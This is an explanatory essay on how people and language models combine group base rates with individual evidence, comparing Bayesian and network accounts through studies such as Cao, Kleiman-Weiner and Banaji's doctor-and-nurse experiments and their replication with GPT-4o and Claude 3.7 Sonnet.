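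Gershman and Cikara point out that inference from small samples can produce the same result without any special memory for rare events. An estimate from little evidence should stay closer to the prior. The formula for imagined cases in the Bayesian sampler, with a mild prior of β = 1, works here for observed ones:

$$\frac{18+1}{26+2}\approx 67.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9+1}{13+2}\approx 66.7\%$$

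The small group looks slightly worse because there is less evidence to move its estimate away from 50%. The difference is only about one percentage point, so a stronger prior would be needed to explain a large effect. With β = 5, the estimates are 63.9% and 60.9%. Costello and Watts, who explain the Linda errors by noise, proposed a model of this kind in 2019. The difference should also shrink when there is a lot of evidence about both groups or very little about either, and experiments that varied the amount of evidence fit that prediction.

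Other psychologists think people use a cruder rule. If good behaviour is common and one group comes up often, people assume the two go together, without keeping track of who did what. That would be closer to pattern matching, though the rule's defenders have also built a Bayesian model of it. Both accounts predict that people in this experiment will prefer the large group, so finding that preference doesn't show which account is right.

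### The same test on language models

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave a version of this task to about 100 people and nine models. The 39 statements were about animals, such as a squirrel who shares his winter nuts with a turtle. After reading them, each participant chose which group to take a teammate from. People chose the small group 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The models chose it 15% of the time on average, with GPT-3.5 at 4%, GPT-5.2 at 12% and the highest, Qwen2.5-14B, at 32%. (Newer models have since replaced all nine.)

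Mai and colleagues conclude that illusory patterns are stronger in models' judgments than in people's. But the choice of a teammate is an indirect measure, because it shows that a model prefers the large group, not whether it judges that the small group behaved badly. They also treat 50% as the answer the evidence supports, while the Bayesian estimates above are 67.9% and 66.7%. Anyone who started from that prior and wanted the best teammate would pick the large group every time, and by that standard the models did better than the people.

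One control experiment is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference. Mai and colleagues made the large group slightly worse, with 16 good statements out of 24 against 9 out of 13 for the small group. Four models still chose the small group only 22% to 35% of the time. The small group comes out ahead with β = 1 or 2, so a Bayesian would need a prior of about β = 3 or more to agree with the models. Such a prior isn't absurd, but the models may be counting good statements without dividing by the size of the group.

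The same four models can compare proportions when the groups are the same size. Given 7 good statements out of 13 for one group and 9 out of 13 for the other, they picked the worse group only 20% to 39% of the time. But group size doesn't fully explain their choices. When both groups had 13 statements and the same proportion of good ones, GPT-4o chose the group that had originally been smaller only 37% of the time, perhaps because of the particular statements or the label.

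Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap between them and people from 31 percentage points to 20. Mai and colleagues also examined three open models with a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can interpret. Features for good behaviour were more than twice as active in total as features for bad behaviour. A reminder to judge by proportions lowered that ratio. When the researchers instead adjusted the ten features that the reminder had changed most, the models chose the small group more often, by 18 to 29 points. This process test shows that the features influence the choice. The result is consistent with the models forming an overall impression from the amount of good news, but they could still be making an internal estimate that depends on sample size.

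The comparison with people also relies on few examples. Each model answered 100 times, but always about the same animals in a different order. In a second task with companies instead of animal groups, people chose the smaller company 40% of the time and the models 31%, a much smaller gap than in the animal task. Llama-8B-IT, which had strongly preferred the large animal group, chose the two companies almost equally often.

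Language models can also get stuck on an early preference, as Bai et al.'s participants did. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models choosing repeatedly between options turn small accidental differences into stable preferences, which new evidence then does little to change. The simulated newcomer in the city stopped exploring because the group it had found was good enough, but the models explored too little even when uncertainty made information most valuable. Their habit therefore looks less like a sensible way to save effort.

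## Combining a person's group with what the person did

A stereotype gives an observer a first guess about a stranger. Once the stranger does something, the observer has to combine that guess with the act. For example, someone who thinks of construction workers as aggressive might see one walk away from an insult. Psychologists call facts about the particular person individuating information, and they have argued since about 1980 over how much the stereotype still affects an observer's judgment once those facts are known.

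### One act against a stereotype

In 1980 the psychologist Anne Locksley and colleagues asked people how assertive a man or a woman was. Some participants knew only the person's sex. Others also read about an act that was either irrelevant to assertiveness, such as buying a book, or relevant to it, such as complaining to a store manager (both examples are from Solanki's 2024 *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective*). Participants rated men as more assertive than women unless they had read about a relevant act, in which case the difference disappeared. A 1982 study of "night people" and "day people" had a similar result. Locksley and colleagues treated the stereotype as a base rate and concluded that people neglect it.

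In the lawyer–engineer study, a useless description of Dick led people to ignore the base rates, but here an irrelevant act did not stop them from using the stereotype.

When people judge a man and a woman who did the same thing almost alike, that is also weak evidence that they ignored gender, because Bayes' rule shrinks the difference between the two judgments when the act is informative. Suppose someone believes that 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive, and that assertive people are 6 times as likely as others to complain to a manager. A man who complains is then 90% likely to be assertive, and a woman 80%. If assertive people are instead 20 times as likely to complain, the figures are 97% and 93%, and a small study could easily miss a gap of four points.

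Rasinski and colleagues objected in 1985 that Locksley's team had not checked the judgements against participants' own beliefs. They also doubted that the same act is equally informative about both sexes. They repeated the experiment, this time also collecting participants' own probability estimates, and got the same ratings. But their participants thought that an assertive act revealed more about a woman than about a man. In the example above, if the likelihood ratio is 6 for men and 13.5 for women, both come out at 90%, so equal ratings are correct. Judged by their own numbers, participants had not ignored the stereotype and, if anything, had revised it too little.

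Other studies found that stereotypes still affect judgments when people know what someone did. Dunning and Sherman (1997) cite work in which people see the same aggressive act as more aggressive when a man does it. One of their examples is a 1988 experiment in which Krueger and Rothbart described a construction worker or a housewife as having bought a bestseller, complained about a product or beaten a child. Solanki, however, cites the same experiment as a case where people mostly disregarded the person's group.

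When the groups are invented, facts about an individual tend to affect judgments more than the person's group does. In one experiment in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, participants learned that Niffians are competent and Laapians are warm. When they knew only the groups, they rated a Niffian as more competent than a Laapian, but contrary facts about the two individuals reversed the ratings. People can probably set aside a stereotype they learned a few minutes ago more easily than one they grew up with.

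### A network of groups, traits and acts

The psychologist Ziva Kunda and the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 1996 that a person's group can change how others interpret what the person did. Theirs is the most developed pattern-matching account of this kind of judgement. In *Making Sense of People*, Thagard and Kunda (1997) represent such a judgement as a network in which every group, trait and act is a node. Positive links join ideas that go together, such as "nurse" and "benevolent", negative links join ideas that conflict, and each link has a weight.

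The nodes for what the observer has seen receive strong activation, and the other nodes all start at the same low level. In each round, a node's activation goes up if its positive neighbours are active and down if its negative neighbours are. After many rounds the values stop changing, and the observer accepts the ideas whose activation is above a threshold, such as 0.

Take a construction worker and a housewife who each hit someone. The blow might have been a punch or a light slap. Suppose the link to "aggressive" is +0.5 from "construction worker", −0.5 from "housewife" and +0.1 from "hit someone". "Hit someone" also has links of +0.4 to both "punch" and "slap". "Punch" has a link of +0.4 with "aggressive" and −0.6 with "slap". In a simplified version of the updating rule, each node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values times the link weights, with the observed nodes fixed at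 1:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{punch}&=0.4+0.4\times\text{aggressive}-0.6\times\text{slap}\\ \text{slap}&=0.4-0.6\times\text{punch}\\ \text{aggressive}&=0.1\pm 0.5+0.4\times\text{punch}\end{aligned}$$

The sign in the last line is plus for the construction worker and minus for the housewife. Starting the three unobserved nodes at 0 gives these values:

| Node | Worker, round 1 | Worker, settled | Housewife, round 1 | Housewife, settled |
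|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Slap | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Aggressive | 0.60 | 0.93 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

After one round, "punch" and "slap" have equal values for both people. The worker's high value for "aggressive" then supports "punch", which lowers the value of "slap". For the housewife, "punch" loses support and "slap" stays active. Before the blow, the value for "aggressive" would have been 0.5 for the worker and −0.5 for the housewife, so the same act raises it by 0.43 for the worker and only 0.10 for the housewife.

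Thagard and Kunda use a network like this to explain a 1980 study in which people saw a push as violent when a Black person did it and as playful when a White person did. Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, report two experiments in which stereotypes affected judgements when the act was ambiguous. They point out that a stereotype can affect a judgement by changing how people understand the act, even if they then ignore the stereotype and judge only by the act. This may partly explain why some studies find an effect of the group and others don't, since a clear act leaves less room for interpretation.

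The network also explains a puzzling result about a construction worker and an accountant who each failed to react to an insult. People rated the two as equally unaggressive but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch or curse at someone. In the network, the failure to react suppresses "aggressive" but leaves "working class" active, which has its own links to punching and cursing.

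Older theories have trouble with this because they put the category first. *Social categorization* (Freeman, 2024) describes models in which people respond to a category by default and consider individual facts only when prompted, for example by a wish to be accurate. In the network, a group has no special status and its influence depends only on its links. Kunda and Thagard's program, IMP, reproduced most of the known findings, which shows that suitable links could produce them but not that people have those links. The theory also covers only quick, automatic impressions, not deliberate corrections such as discounting a stranger's friendliness after remembering that they are at a job interview.

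A base rate has no separate node. In *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (Thagard, 1997), links reflect statistical correlations or causal relations, so a belief that many construction workers are aggressive becomes a heavier link between the "construction worker" and "aggressive" nodes. But since all unobserved nodes start with equal activation, nothing directly represents how common aggression is among people in general. The theory also doesn't specify how much a link should change when someone reads that 30% of a group has a trait. It therefore makes no clear prediction for the base-rate test, and it needs an extra rule to turn an activation of 0.93 into a probability for the amount test.

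### Weighing each item by how informative it is

In the Bayesian account, the group sets the prior odds and the act supplies a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{group, act})}{P(\text{no trait}\mid\text{group, act})}=\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{no trait}\mid\text{group})}\times\frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{trait, group})}{P(\text{act}\mid\text{no trait, group})}$$

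Solanki points out that an observer could start from the act, then update on the group, and reach the same answer. Each piece of information counts only as much as it distinguishes people who have the trait from people who don't.

This makes it difficult to show that people rely too much on groups, because relying heavily on a group is correct when the group is informative. Thalia Vrantsidis and William Cunningham used Bayesian models to get around this problem in the six studies of *When and Why are Social Categories Overused Relative to Individuating Information*. They tested whether people overuse a person's occupation, the category in these studies, in general, when they are mentally busy, or when the occupation and the individual facts agree. Category-first theories suggest that people make less effort in the last two cases.

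People did not consistently overuse occupation in any of these conditions. They did overuse it when their background goals made it especially relevant and they were also short of mental resources, as an employer hiring builders in a hurry might be. This counts against the idea that categories are inherently so easy to use that people fall back on them whenever they are distracted. Occupation is a fairly mild category, though, and the result may not carry over to race or sex.

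Solanki's own experiments applied McCauley and Stitt's check to individuals instead of whole groups. In the first, 590 Michigan State students learned only a person's group. In the second, 540 students learned the group and an act, for example that a woman cries often, and judged how likely she was to be emotional. They also estimated what percentage of women are emotional, what percentage of emotional women cry often, and what percentage of all women cry often.

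The direct judgements and the calculated ones correlated at 0.24 with the group alone and at 0.63 with both kinds of information. It looks as if people follow Bayes' rule better when they have more to combine, but there are reasons to doubt this:

- The questions differed. Only the first experiment made students guess the group's share of the world's population, which is the weak point of McCauley and Stitt's method. Some of the calculated probabilities were over 100%.
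- In the second experiment, the direct judgements correlated at 0.63 with the calculated answer, but also at 0.63 with the estimated percentage of the group who have the trait, and at 0.63 with the estimated percentage of those people who do the act. The full calculation predicted the judgements no better than either of its ingredients.
- Each correlation compared one average per student, so a student who tends to give high numbers to everything would raise it.

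In both experiments, the largest share of direct judgements were more than 20 points away from the calculated ones.

People also have to learn about groups and individuals together, as with the generous players in the stereotype experiments. In *Predicting Choice Behavior of Group Members* (Spieß and Bekkering, 2020), 26 participants watched eight cartoon figures each choose between four vases 50 times, and tried to predict each choice. Four of the figures had the same logo on their shirts. Predictions for these four were closer to the group's average tastes, and further from the figure's own tastes, than predictions for the figures without a logo. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on its own. Relying on the group is sensible early on, when little is known about each figure, but the measure pooled all 50 choices, so it can't distinguish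 this from a lasting distortion.

### People who belong to several groups

In *Explanatory Biases in Social Categorization*, Johnson, Kim and Keil (2016) ask how well we should expect Angie, a Texan woman, to hustle pool. The stereotype of Texans suggests she is good at it, but the stereotype of women suggests she isn't.

Bayes' rule requires the share of Texan women who are good at pool, which can't be calculated from the separate shares for Texans and for women. One shortcut is to treat the two groups as independent evidence. Suppose 10% of all people, 20% of Texans and 5% of women are good at pool. The odds are 1 to 9 for people in general. Being Texan multiplies them by 2.25 and being a woman by about 0.47, which gives a probability of about 11%, nearly the same as the 10% for people in general. But if Texas had a large women's pool league, the true figure could be far higher. Counting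 Texan women directly would solve the problem for Angie, but each further detail, such as her age or job, leaves fewer people to count.

The network works without the combined figure. Both groups send activation through their links until the network settles. Thagard illustrates this with a racial stereotype that some people hold, in which "Black" leads to "aggressive" through an image of poverty. When the person is also well dressed, "businessman" becomes active and the network rejects "aggressive". But a network built only from links to the separate groups would contain no information about the pool league either.

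Some combinations are hard to reconcile. People told about a Harvard-educated carpenter tend to make up an explanation, perhaps that he rejected a professional career on principle. Thagard and Kunda treat this as a separate, deliberate process that starts when the network doesn't reach a good fit.

Johnson and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the person's group is unknown. They propose that people look for the group that best explains a person's traits and use shortcuts to find it. Participants read about an imaginary country where 1 in 10 people belong to a religion known for hard work and humour, and 1 in 10 have an occupation known only for hard work. They were told that Taylor works hard, but not whether Taylor is humorous. This evidence favours neither group, but participants leaned towards the occupation, by about 0.9 on a scale from −5 to 5. They seem to have treated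 the missing information as evidence against the religion.

In another experiment, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely a person was to have an occupation known for two traits. Learning that the person had the second trait as well as the first raised the rating by 0.6, and learning that the person lacked it lowered the rating by 2.8. Bayes' rule can produce this imbalance, though Johnson and colleagues regard it as a bias. For example, if 90% of people in the occupation and 50% of other people have the trait, having it multiplies the odds that a person is in the occupation by 1.8, while lacking it divides them by 5.

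They also report that people treat a person's probable group as certain. Suppose that Sarah, who is awkward and loves science fiction, is 70% likely to be an engineer and 30% likely to be a lawyer, and that 80% of engineers and 20% of lawyers are good at maths. The probability that she is good at maths is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Someone who assumes she is an engineer will say 80%. This error looks more like the result of a network in which one idea is accepted and its rival rejected than of probabilistic inference, although the network's graded activations could also preserve some doubt.

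### Where the theories give different answers

The two accounts can explain many of the same findings. A Bayesian can argue that even when the construction worker and the accountant are both known to be unaggressive, their occupations are still evidence of how likely each is to curse. A Bayesian can also infer that the construction worker's blow was probably a punch.

The accounts differ in what happens next. Links in the network run both ways, so activation passes from "construction worker" to "aggressive", on to "punch" and then back to "aggressive", which in effect counts the group twice. In the example above, the gap between the worker and the housewife on "aggressive" grows from 1.0 before the punch to 1.33 after it. If the link between "aggressive" and "punch" ran only from the act to the trait, the gap would stay at 1.0.

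Bayes' rule counts a person's group once. If aggressive people are three times as likely as others to hit someone, whatever their job, the blow triples both the worker's and the housewife's odds of being aggressive, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. An experiment could check whether people also count the group once by asking them for the probabilities before and after an ambiguous act and, separately, how revealing the act is for each group. No published study seems to have done quite this. Vrantsidis and Cunningham's studies come closest, since double counting should look like overuse of the category, and they usually didn't find any.

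The accounts also differ in how easily they explain the effect of irrelevant reminders. Banaji, Hardin and Rothman (1993), in *Implicit Stereotyping in Person Judgment*, had people unscramble sentences and then judge a man or a woman. After neutral sentences, ratings of the two did not differ. After sentences about dependence, people rated the woman as more dependent than the man. The network explains this easily, because the sentences activate "dependent" and the link from "woman" activates it further. The sentences are not evidence about the woman, so a Bayesian account needs an extra assumption, such as that reminders change which memories people sample. However, many priming experiments from that period have failed to replicate, so this result can't establish which account is right.

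A conclusion can also change how people see the evidence for it. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, contrast the network model with simple rules of thumb in which a cue's value stays fixed regardless of the other cues. In a network, a person who decides that someone is aggressive should come to see an ambiguous act as stronger evidence of aggression than it seemed at first. In Bayesian inference, a belief can change how someone interprets an act, but reaching a verdict adds no new evidence, so it shouldn't make the act more revealing.

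Researchers can adjust both the Bayesian and the network accounts when a prediction fails. Rasinski and colleagues limited this freedom for the Bayesian account by taking its probabilities from participants. Measuring people's associations before the experiment could similarly limit the choice of weights in the network.

### A label and balanced facts for a language model

Few tests of language models combine a group label with facts about an individual in a way that bears on this dispute. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models read a short set of facts with credible points on both sides and judged whether someone had committed a violation. A single category or role cue then pushed towards guilt or innocence. The design follows studies in which angry people relied more on stereotypes and sad people weighed evidence more carefully.

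Tak and colleagues induced anger or sadness in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activity. Neither emotion reliably changed how far its judgements followed the stereotype. They suggest this may be because the model reasoned step by step in every condition, whereas emotions in people mainly affect whether they stop to think. The study compared emotional and neutral versions of the model, which doesn't show how much the label influenced its judgements in the first place. To measure that, an experimenter would have to change only the label while keeping the facts the same, then repeat the comparison with progressively clearer facts. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the label should have less and less influence on the final probability as the facts come to point strongly one way.

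## The doctor and the nurse: using gender statistics and condemning their use

Under Bayes' rule, a person's group can still affect a judgement after the person has done something informative. This can seem unfair when people from two groups have done the same thing. *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) reports what people thought about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. Nearly everyone said the two were equally likely to be doctors and thought badly of someone who disagreed. But when people judged one person at a time, they gave the man a higher probability of being a doctor.

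### Why the same act gives different answers

Suppose a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before learning anything else, an observer puts the odds that the man is the doctor at 7 to 3. The observer also thinks that doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man has performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are on the left. If instead the woman has, the odds that she is the doctor are on the right:

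$$\frac{7}{3}\times 4=\frac{28}{3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3}{7}\times 4=\frac{12}{7}$$

These are probabilities of 90% and 63%. The odds differ by a factor of 5.44, as in the lawyer–engineer study, because the priors are again 70% and 30%.

As with complaints to a store manager, the gap in percentage points shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. If no nurse ever performed surgery, the likelihood ratio would be infinite, and the man and the woman would both be certain to be doctors. Their probabilities can therefore differ only if some nurses perform surgery, and Cao and colleagues point out that some do, for example when they cut out skin cancers.

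### Person X

In the first study, 199 people recruited online read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. When asked to choose between three statements, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors and 7% said the man was more likely. They then read about "Person X", who had the same information and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, participants rated Person X's statement on average 2.1 for fairness, 2.3 for justice, 2.3 for accuracy and 2.4 for intelligence.

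The reaction was much weaker for other jobs. In the second study, 604 people read about a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. At least a third in each group agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. Person X's average ratings were between 3.5 and 3.8, just below neutral.

Differences in base rates can't fully explain this finding, because about the same share of butchers and doctors are men. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the job matters, or that people feel more strongly about gender equality in medicine. They connect the finding to what the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues called "forbidden base rates" in 2000, which are statistics that improve accuracy but that some people find offensive to use.

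In the third study, 402 people learned that one of the two was a doctor and the other a nurse, and compared percentages. Of these, 91% still favoured equal answers. Participants then received 30 cents and could give any part of it to Person X. When Person X had called the man more likely to be the doctor, they gave 4 cents on average, and 65% gave nothing. When Person X had called the two percentages equal, they gave 10 cents on average, and 31% gave nothing. In a further study, people paid to punish someone who had given the unequal answer. The results were similar when Person X put the difference at only 8 percentage points.

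### The same question, one person at a time

The fourth study collected all the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor and the chance that the woman was, then learned one fact about one of them and estimated again. The person had performed surgery, given a patient a sponge bath (which suggests a nurse) or performed CPR (which is weak evidence either way). Participants also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex do the same thing, half of them at the start and half at the end.

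This is the amount test, with every number supplied by the judge. The main analysis covers the 294 people who learned about surgery.

| Average probability that this person is the doctor | Man performed surgery | Woman performed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the surgery | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| Calculated from each participant's own numbers | 87.7% | 72.2% |
| Reported by participants | 86.4% | 78.0% |

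The reported figure for the man is almost exactly right, and the one for the woman is about six points too high. Participants' answers therefore differed by 8.4 points between the man and the woman, about half the 15.5-point difference that follows from their own numbers. Cao and colleagues report that the match also held for individuals, unlike with the students in Lisbon, where the averages hid large individual errors.

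The gap in the reported probabilities is less certain than it looks in the table. Vitali and Banaji, who later reanalysed the data, found it significant on a test that compares averages but not on one that compares ranks. They also found that people who first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery gave lower probabilities (82% for the man and 70% for the woman) than people who made those estimates last (91% and 84%). Making the estimates first may have reminded people that some nurses perform surgery.

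The fifth study gave both tasks to the same 348 people and showed the gap much more clearly. Participants first judged whether a man or a woman who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot or a flight attendant. Their own numbers implied a 94.0% chance that the man was the pilot and a 63.1% chance that the woman was, and they reported 89.7% and 67.8%. After some trivia questions, they answered the original question about surgery and rated Person X.

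This time 79% called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors, and the average rating of Person X rose to 3.3. Cao and colleagues think the first task had made people more aware of base rates. Even so, 71% of participants used gender in their own probabilities and then rejected its use in the question about surgery. The gap between the probabilities for the man and the woman was larger among people who rated Person X more kindly, but Cao and colleagues estimate that even the harshest critics gave the man 91.6% and the woman 81.4%. Only 37 people, however, gave Person X the lowest rating on every scale.

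### Is it more than resemblance?

A man looks more like the typical doctor, so the representativeness heuristic also predicts that people will judge him more likely to be the doctor. Cao and colleagues give two reasons to think it doesn't explain their results. The heuristic predicts only the direction of the difference, but people's answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives. It also ignores how often nurses perform surgery, but participants' answers varied with their own likelihood ratios.

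Both points count against pure resemblance, but they are weaker evidence that people multiplied odds. Someone who starts at 30% for the woman and moves most of the way towards certainty after learning that she has performed surgery will also end up near 72%. Participants had also written down their starting estimate shortly before, which made it hard to forget. In the lawyer–engineer study, people read the base rate in a cover story and never had to state a prior for the person they were judging. This difference in method may explain some of the contrast between the two results.

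### Judging the person who makes the judgement

Cao and colleagues suggest that people may also be reasoning by Bayes' rule when they condemn Person X. Both a sexist and a feminist statistician might say that the man is more likely to be a doctor. If sexists outnumber such statisticians by 5 to 1, and a statistician is twice as likely as a sexist to make the remark, the odds that the speaker is a sexist are still 5 to 2, a probability of 71%. On this account, participants used one base rate to judge the surgeon and another to judge Person X, and neither judgement was a mistake.

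Cao and colleagues didn't test this idea. It fits the fact that participants often called Person X "sexist", and it would explain the smaller gifts of money. It could also explain the differences between jobs, if people think someone can say that most firefighters are men without being prejudiced. It explains the low accuracy ratings less well, because participants were rating the statement, and a sexist can make an accurate statement for bad reasons.

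### Base rates that outlast the facts

Once an observer knows for certain who the doctor is, the base rate adds no information. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, tested whether people then stop using it.

The participants, 574 volunteers on a research website, read that Jonathan and Elizabeth were a doctor and a nurse, without learning which was which. Most said the two were equally likely to be the doctor. Participants also took an Implicit Association Test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people pair each name with each job. A score below zero means a person links "doctor" more easily with Jonathan than with Elizabeth, and a score above zero means the reverse. The average was −0.43.

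Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. They got this right when asked directly, but their average score on the sorting task was −0.20. Scores also move towards zero with practice, but people who had learned only where Jonathan and Elizabeth went on holiday scored −0.30. The fact about Elizabeth had some effect, but not enough to make participants associate "doctor" with her more than with Jonathan.

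The result was similar for a scientist and an artist, and for people with the invented names Lapper and Affina, whom the experimenters introduced as a man and a woman. When both people were men, Matthew and Benjamin, the scores matched the facts regardless of which one was the scientist. This suggests that the gender stereotype caused the failure.

It is less clear what the sorting task measures. Cao and Banaji call the scores implicit beliefs, but note that they are not probabilities, so Bayes' rule can't be used to work out how far they should have moved. A person could have no doubt about Elizabeth's job after reading one sentence about her, and still quickly associate a woman's name with "nurse" because of years of experience. That association looks like pattern matching, but it didn't determine what people said when they had time to think.

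Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017), in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, looked for the same failure in deliberate judgements. They designed tasks in which the facts about an individual made the group's base rate irrelevant, so the accurate answer was also the fair one. People still relied on the base rate. Cao and colleagues call this base rate intrusion, and found it for gender, race, nationality and age. They also compared it with judgements about objects, where fairness isn't at stake, such as spoons, which tend to be metal if intact and plastic if broken.

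Someone who applied Bayes' rule in full would use the base rate for the surgeon but not for Elizabeth. People who use it in both cases may be following a habit that gives roughly the right answer when the evidence is uncertain. We can't tell from the 2018 results alone whether people are following such a habit or making an inference, but the 2017 results make the habit more plausible.

### The same tasks for two language models

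Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave these tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the results may not carry over.

In the hospital task, GPT-4o's average prior that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was 65%. After learning who had performed surgery, both models were nearly certain that this person was the doctor. GPT-4o's average was 96% when the man had operated and 95% when the woman had, and Claude's was 98% and 99%. These figures were so high because the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in more than 99% of responses. Only 35% of the human participants put it at 0%.

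The order of the questions affected the models' answers, as it did people's answers to the hospital task. When Claude estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery before giving its probability, it answered 100% in all 210 responses. When it made those estimates last, its typical answer was 95%. Its typical prior for the man was 71% when the estimates came first and 50% when they came last. A judge with a fixed set of beliefs would give the same answers in either order.

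Vitali and Banaji then repeated the study that combined the pilot task with the question about surgery, collecting 840 responses from each model.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that the man is the pilot | 77% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers implying that flight attendants never talk to air traffic control | 24% | 99% | 96% |
| Probability that the man who talked to controllers is the pilot | 89.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
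| Probability that the woman who did so is the pilot | 67.8% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Called the man and woman who performed surgery equally likely to be doctors | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rating of Person X, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Both models gave the same answer to the question about surgery every time, and Claude always rated Person X's statement as extremely unfair and extremely unjust. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same inconsistency as people, but more strongly.

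People and the models differ less when the surgery question comes without the pilot task, which made people's ratings milder but hardly changed the models'. Without it, people gave Person X a rating of 2.3, compared with 1.8 from GPT-4o and 1.0 from Claude, and the difference between GPT-4o and people was not significant on the rank-based test. In the game with 30 cents, Claude always gave 15 cents to a Person X who had called the two equal and nothing to one who had not. GPT-4o gave about 14 or 15 cents in both cases, although it rated the two statements very differently.

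The models also differed from people on the other jobs. The table shows how often each called the man and the woman equally likely to have the job, followed by the average rating of Person X.

| Job | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 93%, 2.3 | 100%, 1.8 | 100%, 1.0 |
| Butcher | 64%, 3.5 | 96%, 2.9 | 100%, 1.1 |
| Firefighter | 60%, 3.5 | 100%, 2.5 | 39%, 2.4 |
| Construction worker | 59%, 3.8 | 56%, 3.6 | 99%, 1.5 |

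People treated the last three jobs much alike. Each model treated one of them differently, and which one varied between models. The models also failed the rewording test, because their ratings for these jobs depended on whether the question mentioned the man or the woman first. The order made no difference to people's ratings.

### Is it hypocrisy?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, Cao says the human results suggest that people are further from their own values than they think. Vitali and Banaji go further and call using gender statistics while condemning their use "Bayesian hypocrisy", in both people and models. The charge holds only if Person X and the critic made the same judgement.

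The models mostly didn't use gender statistics to judge who was a doctor. They assumed that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which is factually wrong. Given that figure, though, Bayes' rule implies that anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, whatever the base rate for their gender. The man and the woman are then equally likely to be doctors, and Person X's statement is false. The models' own probabilities in the hospital task are consistent with this, since they were almost the same for the man and the woman.

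Vitali and Banaji's evidence for a contradiction comes from the pilot task, where the models did favour the man. But the two tasks are equivalent only if talking to air traffic control and performing surgery are similar kinds of evidence. A judge could consistently think that performing surgery proves someone is a doctor, while talking to controllers leaves a little doubt about whether someone is a pilot.

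The models' figures don't quite support that defence either, because the models nearly always put the share of flight attendants who talk to controllers at 0% too. If that figure is exact, both people are certain to be pilots, and the models' 4 to 6 point lower probability for the woman would be a small case of base rate intrusion.

The 0% could also be "almost never" rounded down. GPT-4o moved from a prior of about 13% for the woman to about 92%, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 77. If surgery were equally strong evidence, the man would be 99.5% likely to be the doctor and the woman 96.6%. Person X would then be right, but only by three points, and "equally likely" would be a fair approximation. So the models' answers about doctors and pilots may be inconsistent, but only by a few percentage points.

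The other jobs give the charge more support. Many people who aren't butchers have carved up a pig, so this defence doesn't work for the butcher question, yet Claude called the man and the woman equally likely to be butchers every time. For firefighters, Claude gave what Vitali and Banaji count as the Bayesian answer in 61% of responses, but its average rating of Person X's statement was still 2.4. Even if every response that said "equally likely" had given the lowest possible rating, the rest would average only about 3.3, which is below neutral. So Claude often gave a poor rating to a statement it had just agreed with.

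Vitali and Banaji mention that the models may be matching Person X's remark to a learned pattern of taboo claims about gender. The firefighter result and the near-identical ratings of 1 for the doctor both fit this well. Such a reaction would not depend on whether the remark was true, which may be why the model could agree with it and condemn it in the same conversation.

The defence that surgery is conclusive evidence of being a doctor holds for the roughly 35% of human participants in the hospital task who estimated that no nurses perform surgery. For them, "equally likely" was the right answer, but the defence fails for the other 65%. Without the participants whose own estimates implied certainty, the calculated average probability of being a doctor was roughly 83% for the man and 53% for the woman.

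The first study didn't ask for these beliefs, but we can estimate how many participants the defence doesn't cover. Suppose they resembled the participants in the hospital task, where 19% did not start out favouring the man. Of the 93% who said "equally likely", at most 35 percentage points could come from people who thought surgery conclusive, and at most 19 from people who didn't favour the man. That leaves at least 39% of participants whose answers conflicted with their own beliefs. The same reasoning applied to the 71% in the combined study leaves at least 36%.

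Even these people may not be hypocrites. Someone who has never thought about nurses performing surgery can sincerely answer that a man and a woman who have both done it are equally likely to be doctors, and notice the exceptions only when a researcher asks for a percentage. Researchers could check this by telling all participants in advance that, say, 10% of nurses perform surgery, then asking them to estimate the probabilities and rate Person X for the same hospital.

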